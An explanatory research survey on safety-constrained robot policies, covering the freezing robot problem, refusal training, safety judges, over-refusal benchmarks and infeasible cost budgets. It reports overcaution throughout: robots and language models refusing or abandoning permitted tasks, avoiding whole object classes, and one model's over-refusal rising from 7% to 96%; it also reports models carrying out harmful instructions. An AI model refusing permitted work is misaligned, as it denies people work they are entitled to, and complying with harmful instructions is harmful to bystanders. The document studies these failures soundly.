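Roboticists had seen the same kind of pessimism in crowd navigation long before VLAs. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause analysed it in a 2010 conference paper as the "freezing robot problem". In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) defines the problem as occurring once an environment passes a certain level of complexity and the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, even though a usable path typically exists.

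One cause is that a robot's predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks. Suppose its prediction of a pedestrian's position is off by up to 0.3 m for every second it looks ahead. After five seconds, each person could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 1.5 m, which covers about 7 m². Three such circles have about the same total area as a 20 m² room.

Better predictions solve this in a sparse crowd, but Trautman argues that even perfect predictions fail in a dense one. If people are walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner given their exact paths finds no gap and goes all the way round them, because it doesn't take into account that they would step aside. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

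Trautman and Krause's solution, interacting Gaussian processes, predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together. It starts with a separate probability distribution over each person's path and multiplies them, along with a factor for every pair of people or robot and person at every moment:

1 − α · exp(−distance / 2h²)

The factor is small when two agents are close together, so joint futures with near-collisions become improbable. The setting h controls how much space the agents need, and α, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the rule applies. The robot finds the most probable joint future, takes the next step planned for it there, observes the crowd and repeats. A path through the crowd can now be probable, because people make room in the most likely future.

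Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Their robot completed 488 runs of 6 m through a university cafeteria at lunchtime over about three months. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, an extended version of the cooperative planner that accounts for people's different destinations performed about as well as a human driving the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the extended version. A simpler reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

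The planner that left out cooperation was also more dangerous, since abrupt evasive moves can cause collisions. The cooperative approach depends on people noticing the robot. Customers in a crowd could barely see the first version, so the researchers gave it a torso-sized frame, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. An operator also stayed within a few metres for safety, which probably affected how people moved.

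*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the diagnosis that most navigation algorithms lack a model of cooperation. *Frozone* (2020) predicts the area in which a robot is likely to freeze and steers around it, which lowered the freezing rate compared with earlier methods. According to the paper, though, a robot can't avoid freezing altogether without people's cooperation. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) reviews systems that seek this cooperation by asking permission to pass between two people talking, or by using speech and light touch to clear a path.

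Constrained VLAs may also freeze when they work among people. SafeVLA's five safety rules all concern rooms and objects, which don't move out of the way, so a policy that learned caution from them wouldn't learn that a person might.

### When is stopping the right response?

Zhang and colleagues tested what SafeVLA does when it can't succeed. They built scenes with new goals and unfamiliar instructions, in which every model failed almost every time:

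| Policy | Mean cost per episode |
|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 2.20 |
| SPOC (imitation only) | 14.63 |
| FLaRe (trained for success only) | 71.68 |

If FLaRe's episodes ran for the full 600 steps, it committed a violation about every eight steps. Training for success alone gave FLaRe nearly five times SPOC's safety cost when the task was impossible, mostly through repeated collisions. Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA instead explored cautiously for a while and often mostly stopped moving if it found no solution. SafeVLA evidently did try, since its safety cost was 2.20, slightly above its 1.85 on ordinary navigation, and a robot that gave up immediately would have had a cost of zero.

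Stopping was a good response here. Once the chance of success is close to zero, continuing adds risk for almost no benefit, and under the rule comparing success with expected violations, the robot should stop for any multiplier above zero. FLaRe has no such rule, so its training does not discourage it from continuing to bump into the furniture.

The test can't show whether SafeVLA recognises impossible tasks or just stops whenever a task is hard. The scenes counted as impossible only because these three models failed in them, and a better robot might have completed some. A robot is right to stop looking for a mug that isn't in the house, but if it also stops when the mug is behind a row of glasses, it abandons a task it could finish with a careful detour.

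To tell these apart, researchers would need to test the robot on matched pairs of tasks, one possible and one impossible, and count how often it stops in each. The existing results give only indirect evidence. SafeVLA completed 86.5% of ordinary navigation tasks, so it can't have abandoned many of them. In unfamiliar types of scene, it succeeded about as often as FLaRe, which suggests that caution wasn't making it quit tasks that FLaRe could finish. It failed 36% of fetching tasks, and some of those failures may have been needless stops.

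## Do safety-trained robots avoid whole classes of object?

A policy avoids a whole class of object when it treats the object as dangerous in itself and stops doing tasks that use it safely. For example, a robot that has learned not to hand a knife to a toddler may also stop using knives to slice bread. No published constrained-learning paper appears to have measured this failure. The closest evidence comes from robots that learn from demonstrations to refuse tasks. On a real arm, this training almost eliminated hazardous actions and left average success on safe tasks about the same. But in one simulation, it cut success on permitted tasks from 94% to 77% when they differed from the refused task only in the object.

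### How a policy comes to avoid a kind of object

A safety rule can cover a whole class of objects. SafeVLA's rule on dangerous equipment, for example, penalises any contact with a listed object, whatever the robot is doing. Suppose stoves are listed and someone asks the robot to turn one off, which takes five steps of contact and succeeds 80% of the time. If a completed task earns a reward of 1 and the Lagrange multiplier is subtracted for each step of contact, trying is better than standing still only while the multiplier is below 0.8/5 = 0.16. With SafeVLA's settings, one early update on the fetching task could raise the multiplier to about 0.19, and the robot would then get more reward, net of penalties, by leaving the stove on.

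Cost labels can also ignore context even when nobody has written a rule about a class of object. A simulator that flags any contact with a stove gives the same cost whether the burner is hot or cold. Similarly, a neural network that learns costs from people's judgements could learn to assign a cost to knives if every labelled episode with a knife happened to be unsafe.

Refusal training data has the same weakness. The demonstrations show the robot carrying out permitted requests, and holding still or backing away on forbidden ones. If knives appear only in the forbidden requests, "back away from knives" fits the data as well as "don't give knives to children", and is probably easier to learn. Only demonstrations of permitted tasks with knives can distinguish the two rules.

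### HazardArena's paired scenes

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark that tests whether a robot can tell a dangerous use from a safe one. Each hazardous scene has a safe twin with the same setting and nearly the same movements. In one pair, the robot has to put a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stovetop in the hazardous one. The benchmark has 51 hazardous scenarios in seven categories (food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity), and the main tests use ten pairs. Because the movements are so similar, a robot that completes the safe task but not the unsafe one probably isn't failing just from clumsiness.

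The benchmark records three stages in each episode:

- Attempt: the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object.
- Commit: the gripper, or the object it is moving, reaches a position from which the task is about to be completed, such as just above the opening of a pet's bowl. The robot doesn't need a firm grasp.
- Success: the simulator registers the task as complete, which in an unsafe scene means that the hazard has occurred.

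A stage counts only if the robot has already reached the one before it. The commit stage identifies robots that would have caused harm if they had carried out the task competently. On the unsafe version of a task with an electrical socket, a VLA called NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% versus 36%) but committed far more often (62% versus 46%). Comparing success alone would make NORA look slightly safer.

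Chen and colleagues first trained four VLAs on 1,000 safe demonstrations, 100 for each of the ten tasks. The robots became better at the hazardous tasks too, though they had never seen one. They then generated 1,000 refusal demonstrations automatically and mixed them 1:1 with the safe ones. In a refusal demonstration, the robot begins the task, approaches the relevant area and returns to its home position before the commit stage. They tested this on two of the VLAs:

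| Policy | Training | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | safe only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter | safe and refusal | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0 | safe only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0 | safe and refusal | 36% | 4% | 6% |

The fall in commits matters most here because it shows that the robots turned back early and did not just fail at the last step.

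### The losses behind a steady average

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with π0 on a real Franka arm. They used five families of task, each with two safe instructions and one unsafe one, and ran 100 trials per instruction. For safety, the baby was a soft mannequin, the cigarette was unlit and the power strip was unplugged.

| Task | Safe success, safe-only training | Safe success, with refusals | Unsafe completion, safe-only training | Unsafe completion, with refusals |
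|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
| Inserting something in an outlet | 33% | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 55% | 33% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaners | 29% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 35% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 47.4% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

Refusal training cut unsafe completions from 39.6% to 0.4%, far more than chance could explain, while average safe success rose slightly. But the rise came entirely from the cigarette task. Across the other four tasks, average safe success fell by almost 3 points, including drops of 6 points on the baby task and 7 on the valuables task.

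If each safe figure combines the 200 trials of its two instructions, those losses are about 1.7 and 1.4 standard errors, so either could be chance. Together they are a little over two standard errors, but they are also the two worst of five results, and selecting the worst results makes a gap that size more likely to appear by chance.

The two tasks may be alike in that only the object changes, while the destination stays the same. In the examples that Chen and colleagues give, a robot is allowed to hand a baby a toy but not a knife, and to throw away rubbish but not a ring. In the outlet task, the destination changes from a harmless slot to a socket, and safe success stayed at 33%. A robot that had learned to back away from babies and bins, whatever it was holding, would produce this pattern, but five tasks are too few to confirm that explanation.

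The simulations give more direct evidence that the robots relied on appearances. After refusal training, the remaining hazardous actions were concentrated in pairs whose safe and unsafe versions looked or read alike, such as a dining task and one that involved handing something to a baby. Hazards with an obvious visual sign, such as a socket or a stove, had almost disappeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training "degenerates into surface pattern matching" when the two versions are easy to confuse.

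These were cases of refusing too little, but the same shortcut could make a robot refuse too much when a safe task resembles a hazard. The published averages could hide this, because π0 failed 64% of the safe simulated tasks before refusal training and could have started refusing many of those without any change in its success rate. The attempt rate would help to distinguish refusals from failed attempts. It ranged from 74% to 100% on the safe tasks before refusal training, but Chen and colleagues don't report it for afterwards.

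The safe tests also used tasks that the robots had practised. A robot could pass them by memorising which requests to carry out, and still refuse an unfamiliar but safe use of a power bank.

### When one refusal spreads to other tasks

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, measured how forbidding a robot one task affects its success at others. They took OpenVLA-OFT policies that could already do groups of ten simulated tabletop tasks, forbade one task at a time, and tested the other nine. The forbidden tasks were ordinary, such as putting a bottle on a rack. The table shows success on the permitted tasks.

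| Training | Different goals | Bowl from different places | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 94.4% | 99.2% | 94.2% |
| Hold still on the forbidden task, no other examples | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| Return home on the forbidden task, plus permitted examples | 94.4% | 91.9% | 77.2% |
| Hold still on the forbidden task, plus permitted examples | 93.7% | 96.9% | 93.1% |

A policy trained only on refusals stopped doing any task. Adding permitted examples restored most of its ability, which supports the idea that data without safe uses leads to avoidance. The third row follows the HazardArena approach. It worked well when the tasks had different goals, but success fell by 17 points when every task was to put a grocery item in a basket and only the item differed. Each figure in that column covers 360 episodes, so the drop is much too large to be chance, although each setting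 had only one training run.

Some of the loss might disappear with longer training. In a separate run on the grocery tasks, success on permitted items was 28% after 100 updates, 64% after 200 and 75% after 300, so it was still rising when training stopped. The hold-still version reached about 93% after 300 updates. The two versions teach different responses, and it isn't clear why returning home should spread to permitted items more than holding still does.

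Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, found more damage from a cruder method. They tried to remove a skill by subtracting from the policy's weights the change that training on that skill alone had produced. This worked selectively for five of ten skills. In new starting positions, the other nine skills kept only 52% of their usual success on average, ranging from 78% to 4% depending on which skill was removed. In the one tested group where tasks differ by object, success collapsed on the permitted tasks as well as the forbidden one.

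Both experiments found serious damage where tasks share a movement and differ by object, though weight subtraction isn't safety training. The kitchen problem is slightly different because the same knife appears in both safe and unsafe tasks. The nearest test comes from Liu and colleagues, who checked the permitted tasks whose instructions were most closely related to a forbidden one. In the group with different goals, the hold-still policies did at least as well on these tasks as the original policy.

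### False alarms by kind of hazard

Chen and colleagues also tested a separate safety judge, a vision-language model that takes the instruction and camera image as input and can make the robot hold still instead of acting. This test is the nearest thing to a published measurement of excess caution by class, although the classes are types of hazard, not types of object.

| Hazard | Dangerous scenes stopped | Safe scenes stopped by mistake |
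|---|---|---|
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Personal injury | 93% | 22% |
| Chemicals | 73% | 13% |
| Electricity | 100% | 5% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

A robot with this judge would stop in a third of the safe scenes in the fire category, but would never stop anyone from throwing away a wallet. The judge wrongly stopped 25% of safe scenes when it received only the text, compared with 14% when it also received the image. The text probably names the objects but not everything that makes the scene safe.

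### Over-refusal by language models in a hospital room

In a larger study, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested decisions without any movement. They gave 72 language models control of a simulated robot in a room with three patients. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as one to ignore an emergency alarm, and 270 harmless rewrites with roughly the same sentence structure. The model could refuse or reply with one of 11 robot skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. Software acknowledged each command as if the robot had carried it out, and another language model scored the responses.

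On average, the models violated medical ethics on 54.4% of the harmful instructions and refused 11.9% of the harmless ones. Over-refusal was below 10% for 44 of the 72 models and above 50% for only one. The over-refusal rate understates excess caution because it counts only explicit refusals, not cases where a model completed half the job or asked for confirmation it didn't need.

Across all the models, violation rate and over-refusal rate were not significantly correlated (−0.10, p = 0.41). But the correlation was −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models, so within those families the versions that violated less tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

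Both results can be true. Newer models tended to violate less, and better judgement can reduce violations without more refusals. Models in the same family probably have more similar judgement, so the difference between them may come mostly from how readily they refuse. Families would then differ in how close they are to the success-versus-violation frontier, while members of one family would sit at different points along it. Seven models per family is a small sample, and Nakao and Takemoto describe their statistics as exploratory.

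A general reminder to be responsible, added to the prompts of the 17 models with the most violations, reduced their average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The share of harmless instructions refused didn't change significantly across the 17 models as a group, but for one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, it rose from 7% to 96%.

These results don't show how a robot would move. A model that accepts a request to fetch a syringe could still control an arm that avoids syringes, and the study assumes that every skill works perfectly.

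### Evidence that robots refuse too little

Several recent studies point to the opposite problem, in which robots carry out requests they should refuse. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) found that seven leading models refused 73% of harmful requests in text but only about a fifth when controlling a simulated robot. On a physical robot, the refusal rate was 18% or 41%, depending on the form of control.

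Some of those refusals were for reasons that would also apply to safe tasks. In one setting, a model refused half of its trials with a toaster because it couldn't verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool. Refusing was right because the instruction was dangerous, but the benchmark has no harmless versions of its tasks, so it can't show whether the model would also refuse safe requests involving a toaster.

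*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) tested both hazardous and harmless household instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, controlling a low-cost arm, refused none of the 15 hazardous instructions. When a separate safety check asked it beforehand whether it would carry out each instruction, it declined all 15 hazardous ones and none of the 15 harmless ones. In one of the three tasks, the harmless alternative to vitamins was gummy snacks. This suggests that a large model can judge an action in context without rejecting everything that resembles a hazard. But with only 15 harmless trials, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 20%.

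A related skill is abstention, which means not acting on an instruction that is unclear or impossible. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested it with 6,069 instructions about photographs of real scenes. Some instructions, for example, refer to an object that isn't there, and others are physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model abstained on 39.0% of the instructions, and Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a planner designed for robots, abstained on 16.5%.

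A prompt that explained when to abstain and gave examples raised the planner's abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000 instructions. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The planner may have learned to spot bad instructions, or it may have become much more reluctant to act, as MedGemma did.

A robot can refuse too few dangerous tasks and too many safe ones. The safety judge that Chen and colleagues tested missed every property hazard but stopped a third of the safe scenes in the fire category. The studies of under-refusal are good evidence that current language models need more caution when they control robots. But none of the models in them had trained under a cost budget, so the studies are weak evidence that constrained policies don't avoid whole classes of object.

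### The missing measurement in constrained learning

The main constrained-learning experiments on VLAs don't report whether a policy avoids particular classes of object. Zhang and colleagues report SafeVLA's success on navigation, pick-up and fetching, and its violations of each safety rule, but don't separate success on dangerous objects from success on others. ShieldVLA's results are broken down by environment. SafeDojo's are broken down by task, and some tasks differ only in the grocery item, but its safety cost is for touching an obstacle, whatever the item.

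SafeVLA's overall results rule out very broad avoidance. It completed 92.8% of pick-up tasks, failing about 12 of the 171 test episodes, so it can't have refused more than about 12 targets. It could still have avoided a narrow class of object. If 5% of the targets had been things like knives, SafeVLA could have ignored all nine of them and still scored 92.8%.

Zhang and colleagues chose each target at random from the kinds of object in the scene. If any of those kinds were also on the list of dangerous equipment, the robot could have succeeded only by breaking a rule, and failing would have brought a smaller penalty. Reporting SafeVLA's and FLaRe's success rates separately for such targets would show whether the constraint made a difference. Testing whether the robot avoids hazardous objects even when the rules allow contact would also require new tasks, in which it has to use each object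 safely in a way it hadn't practised.

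## What happens when no policy can meet the budget?

If no policy can meet the budget, training with a Lagrange multiplier keeps raising the weight on violations until the task reward hardly matters. The robot then learns to minimize violations, even if it gets little done. Several methods avoid this, but each requires someone to decide in advance which requirement to relax.

### Four kinds of infeasibility

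A robot arm bolted to a table usually breaks no safety rules while it stands still, so it can meet even a budget of zero violations. A conflict arises when standing still also breaks rules, or when the robot is required to finish the task.

| Kind of conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Every policy exceeds the budget | A legged robot may fall in at most 5% of its walks over rubble, but the best controller its motors allow falls in 10% |
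| A violation is unavoidable from the starting state | Someone shoves a humanoid, and it is already toppling towards a bystander when the policy takes over |
| Two constraints can't both hold | A robot carrying a full pan must keep it level and also keep its distance from a child who runs at it |
| The task requires the forbidden act | A robot has to put a bottle into a wine rack, but a rule forbids tilting whatever it carries |

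The wine rack task differs from the others because a policy can meet its budget. A robot that leaves the bottle on the counter breaks no rules, but it never succeeds. Training can therefore converge normally, and the conflict between the task and the budget shows up only as a low success rate.

A budget can be infeasible because a violation is unavoidable from a few starting states. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated a point on a line that must stay within 1 unit of the centre and can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. If it starts at 0.8 and moves outwards at a speed of 1, it needs a distance of 0.5 to stop, so it reaches 1.3 even at full braking. A violation was unavoidable from 350 of 4,096 random starts (8.5%). If each of these adds at least one violating step, no policy can have a mean cost below 0.085. A budget of 0.05 would then be infeasible, even though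 the point can stay safe from over 90% of starts.

### How the multiplier runs away

Suppose a policy's cost stays 3 above its budget whatever it does. With the step size of 0.035 that Zhang and colleagues used for SafeVLA, each update raises the multiplier λ by 0.035 × 3 = 0.105. Their navigation training lasted 15 million steps, or about 3,660 updates of 4,096 steps each. The division by 1 + λ described earlier makes the weight on the task reward 1/(1 + λ).

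| Updates | Multiplier | Weight on task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 49% |
| 100 | 10.5 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 105 | 0.9% |
| 3,660 | 384 | 0.3% |

After 100 updates, an action that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points is worth taking only if it adds fewer than 0.01 expected violations.

The damage also continues after its cause is removed. Suppose a faulty collision sensor produced the excess cost, and engineers fixed it at the end of this run. With a navigation budget of 2.3, λ can fall by at most 0.08 per update, so it would need about 4,700 more updates to return to zero, which is more than the original training took.

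The multiplier λ never settles because it has no optimal value. For any λ, the best policy's score is at most its reward minus 3λ. Training adjusts λ to make this score as low as possible, and increasing λ always lowers it.

*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves that the correct multiplier has an upper limit if some policy stays strictly under the budget. If completing the task earns a reward of 1, the limit is at most 1 divided by the margin by which that policy stays under the budget. For example, if standing still causes no violations and the budget is 2.3, the correct multiplier is at most 1/2.3, or about 0.43. A much higher value during training then means the multiplier has overshot or learning is slow, not that no policy can meet the budget.

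The penalty can overwhelm the task reward long before λ reaches the hundreds. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. The robot mostly ignored the boundary with a penalty weight of 1, and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

In a state where no policy can meet the budget, the constraint's multiplier should grow without limit, because the robot can only reduce the harm. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives each state its own multiplier and proves that it grows this way in infeasible states. The multiplier is zero in states where the constraint makes no difference, and finite on the boundary between feasible and infeasible states. If all states shared one multiplier, the infeasible 8.5% of starts would raise it for the other 91.5%, and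 a robot that could have finished its task safely would stop attempting it.

### Infeasible, or just slow to learn?

Almost every run looks infeasible early in training. SafeVLA's navigation cost usually took about a million steps, or 240 updates, to fall below its limit. If training had stopped after 200 updates, a feasible budget would have looked impossible to meet.

Slow learning can also look like an infeasible budget. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) notes that the multiplier grows at the start because the robot hasn't yet learned to satisfy the constraint, and that large values can make learning unstable. The cost then stays high and the multiplier keeps growing, as they would if no policy could meet the budget. Training rules such as the one in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) raise the multiplier until the policy satisfies the constraint, which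 assumes that some policy can.

One policy that meets a budget proves the budget is feasible, but training many that exceed it doesn't prove that no policy could meet it. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) gave two constrained algorithms a budget of 0.05 falls per episode on three simulated running robots. They also measured how often their own trained policy fell with the separate recovery controller that normally catches it switched off.

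| Falls per episode (budget 0.05) | HalfCheetah, two legs | Ant, four legs | Unitree Go1, four legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.007 | 0.103 | 0.956 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.001 | 0.326 | 0.377 |
| SafeExplorer, recovery controller off | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that constrained training finds no feasible policy for Ant or Go1. Their own policy also misses the budget on both robots without the recovery controller, though they intend the controller to stay on. A robot that just stood upright would probably fall less than once in 20 episodes, so it is more likely that the algorithms failed to find a policy that meets the 0.05 budget than that none exists.

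Training a policy to minimise cost and ignore the task would help to show whether any policy can meet the budget. If the trained policy's cost falls below the budget, the budget is feasible. If its cost levels off well above the budget, the budget is probably infeasible, although the algorithm might have missed a safer policy.

Another option is to start from a controller already known to be safe. In their work on safe Pareto optimal policies, Li and colleagues guarantee with high probability that no policy they run during learning exceeds its limits. Their main algorithms need a strictly safe policy and its costs beforehand, and for a self-driving car they suggest a cautious rule-based controller. Without a known safe policy, the learner must first find one, and it exceeds the limits by a bounded amount while searching.

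### Recovery steps

*Constrained Policy Optimization* has no multiplier that builds up over time. Each update looks for the change to the policy's parameters θ that raises reward the most, while bringing the estimated cost within the budget and changing the robot's behaviour by no more than a small amount δ. If the policy is too far over the budget, no change that small will do, and the algorithm takes the cost-cutting step described earlier, which ignores reward:

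θ_new = θ − √(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b

Here b is the gradient of the cost, and H is a matrix that measures how much changes in the parameters alter the robot's behaviour. Each recovery step lowers the estimated cost by √(2δ · bᵀH⁻¹b). If each step lowers it by 0.4 and the policy is 3 over its budget, the policy needs eight recovery steps before training can optimize for reward again.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* introduces a recovery step for policies that exceed a budget because of approximation errors. If the budget is infeasible, every update is a recovery step, and no update aims to improve the robot's task performance. But the method recalculates its weights at each update instead of accumulating a multiplier, so normal training resumes as soon as the budget becomes feasible.

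Recovery steps can also permanently reduce a robot's reward when the budget is feasible. Wagner and colleagues prove this with a small example, adapted here to a robot. The robot can enter a kitchen or stay out. Inside, it can pick up a cup, which earns the reward, or reach carelessly and perhaps break a glass. The best policy always enters and picks up the cup. But a robot that is still sometimes careless can break fewer glasses by entering less often, and a recovery step never makes it enter more often. If it starts by entering 30% of the time, it will never enter more often than that, even after it has stopped being careless.

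### Paying for a looser budget

The same problem arises in model predictive control, where a robot plans a short way ahead at every step and the planner cannot return a plan if none satisfies every constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) describes the usual solution, which is to let the plan exceed a constraint by some amount σ, called slack, and add a penalty of ρσ. Limits on motor commands need no slack, because a robot can always choose a permitted command. Limits on the robot's state do need it, because the robot cannot guarantee its distance from someone who steps in front of it.

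A cost budget d can have slack too:

maximise J_r(π) − h(ζ) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d + ζ, with ζ ≥ 0

Here ζ is the extra budget and h(ζ) is the penalty for using it. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies the same idea to forecasting, following work by Hounie and colleagues on "resilient" constraints. The method loosens the limit until the benefit of a little more slack equals the added penalty.

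The robot that could reach directly, take a careful detour or stand still succeeds 40% of the time under a budget of 1, and each extra unit of budget adds 0.4 to its success rate. If loosening the budget by ζ carries a penalty of 0.4ζ², the marginal penalty is 0.8ζ, which matches the gain of 0.4 at ζ = 0.5. The budget therefore rises to 1.5 and the success rate to 60%. Under a budget of 4, an extra unit adds only 0.0125, so the budget loosens by just 0.016. Resilient constraints therefore loosen mostly where a tight budget reduces task success the most.

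Slack also keeps the multiplier from growing without bound. If the cost stays 3 over the budget, this penalty makes the multiplier settle at 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. With a constant penalty of ρ per unit of slack, the multiplier can never exceed ρ, so capping the multiplier is equivalent to allowing slack at a constant penalty per unit. *ShieldVLA* caps its safety weight this way.

According to the paper on robust MPC, slack only keeps the planner from failing, and the robot may still break the rule. Redefining the cost to get a feasible budget has the same weakness. Daneshmand and colleagues also tried a cost of 1 for each step the robot spent far from its upright pose, with a limit of 5 per episode. Both algorithms met this limit on Ant, but during training the robot still fell at least 9 times as often with one and at least 12 times as often with the other as it did with SafeExplorer.

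### A fixed order of priority

When constraints conflict, training may decide almost arbitrarily which one the robot breaks. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives each constraint its own multiplier, which rises while the robot violates that constraint. Suppose a robot may tilt its pan too far once per episode and come too close to a person once, but every policy commits at least three of these violations per episode. If all three are tilts, an update with SafeVLA's step size raises the tilt multiplier by 0.07 and lowers the other by 0.035. Before long, tilting carries the larger penalty, so the robot switches to coming too close, and later it switches back. Both multipliers rise over time, and the finished robot's behaviour depends on when training stops.

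A fixed order avoids this. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the mean cost and also a stricter quantity that takes into account how much cost varies between episodes. Each update follows the same sequence:

1. If no small change can bring the mean cost within its limit, reduce the mean cost.
2. If the mean can meet its limit but the stricter quantity can't, reduce the stricter quantity while keeping the mean within its limit.
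3. If both can hold, raise the reward.

None of these steps guarantees that the share of very costly episodes stays within its limit.

The method of Wagner and colleagues also puts lowering cost ahead of raising reward. They prove that, even when zero cost is impossible, an idealised version of the method reaches the lowest possible cost and then the highest reward at that cost. But a strict order can give absurd results. If standing still lowered the mean cost from 0.100 to 0.099, the robot would have to stand still, however many tasks it gave up.

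### Predicting whether safety can still be kept

A robot can be safe now and still be certain to break a rule later. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with emergency braking. A robot moving at 2 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 1 m to stop, so if it is 0.8 m from a wall ahead, it can't avoid hitting it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes the safe set, where the robot currently breaks no rule, from the feasible set, where it can keep following every rule.

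For a budget above zero, *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses V*(s), the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from state s. The budget δ is still feasible from s if V*(s) ≤ δ. Suppose a robot has used 3 of its budget of 4. If the safest way to finish the task has an expected cost of 1.5, the robot can no longer finish within its budget, and it should stop if stopping costs less.

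Zhang, Singh and colleagues use such predictions to give the robot a different goal in each kind of state. Where safety is possible, it maximises reward without breaking the rule. Where it isn't, it minimises the worst violation. A learned filter corrects the actions that the task policy proposes by minimising

‖a − a_proposed‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, a) + margin)

where Q predicts the worst violation that will follow action a. A large λ does no harm here, because it affects only the filter and the task policy still trains on reward alone. In fact, λ has to be large. On the point that must stay near the centre, cutting its maximum to a quarter lowered the share of safe episodes from 100% to 0.01%, counting only starts where safety was possible.

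They also trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to stay out of a protected area, representing a person, after being pushed. They ran 4,096 episodes per method. The comparison filter uses a simplified model of how the robot moves, and its row shows results for the setting with the highest safety rate.

| Method | Safe episodes | Task return | Deepest intrusion when every method failed |
|---|---|---|---|
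| No filter | 21.5% | 123 | 0.25 m |
| Simplified-model filter | 84.5% | 116 | 0.17 m |
| FAITH | 85.5% | 80 | 0.15 m |

FAITH clearly did better than no filter, but its one-point lead in safe episodes over the simpler filter could be due to chance. Every method failed in at most about 600 episodes, and the depth of intrusion varied widely among those failures, so the 2 cm gap in depth may also be due to chance. FAITH's return was about 30% lower than the simpler filter's because it gave up balance to stay clear of the protected area.

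On a real G1, the robot recovered its balance after a light push. After a hard push, it fell away from the boxes that marked the protected area and landed on its legs and torso. These were demonstrations without statistics, and the measure of harm doesn't account for how hard a falling robot might hit someone. The designers set this priority by defining safety as protecting people, so a fall didn't count as a violation.

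When trouble is predicted, a robot can also switch to a separate recovery controller, which may be able to save it from states the original one cannot recover from. Daneshmand and colleagues collected 200 states in which a simulated two-legged walker was about to fall. Left alone, the walker fell within about 20 steps in 88–97% of them, but a good recovery controller saved it in 97%. Training with this controller led to about 9,600 falls, compared with 38,000 without one. Training with a controller that saved the walker in only 72% of the states led to 120,000 falls, and the walker learned almost nothing. A recovery controller therefore needs testing on states like these before it is used.

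### When the task requires breaking the rule

In SafeVLA-Bench, putting a bottle into a wine rack requires tilting it past the 15-degree limit, so Fan and colleagues dropped the tilt rule for that task. Each rule lists the features a task must have for the rule to apply and the features that cancel it. These lists are the same for every robot and contain no exceptions written for individual tasks, so they are easy to inspect.

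This solution is cruder than it needs to be because the benchmark scores whole episodes, so a rule can only be cancelled for the entire task. A robot could carry an open bottle across the kitchen on its side, pouring wine on the floor, without recording a tilt violation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can therefore miss violations in the parts of a task where the rule should apply. A narrower exception could allow tilting only close to the rack.

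Conflicts are often less obvious than this one. Fan and colleagues looked at the 58 tasks on which at least three policies succeeded. On 26 of them, even the policy with the lowest violation rate broke a rule in some of its successes, and on four tasks it did so in more than half. One of the four is turning on a microwave (57%). As with the drawer task described earlier, this doesn't prove that the violations are unavoidable. Fan and colleagues call the choice between keeping and relaxing a rule a "specification decision", which their measurements can prompt but not settle.

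Designers are best placed to make that decision when there is no time to ask, such as when a humanoid is already falling. They can also test the consequences in simulation first. But they can't foresee every household or every good reason for a robot to touch a stove.

Users know their own circumstances, so they might reasonably let a robot tilt a corked bottle or accept a scuffed door frame for a faster delivery. It is harder to justify letting them waive a rule that protects other people, such as a limit on contact force, because those people haven't agreed to the risk.

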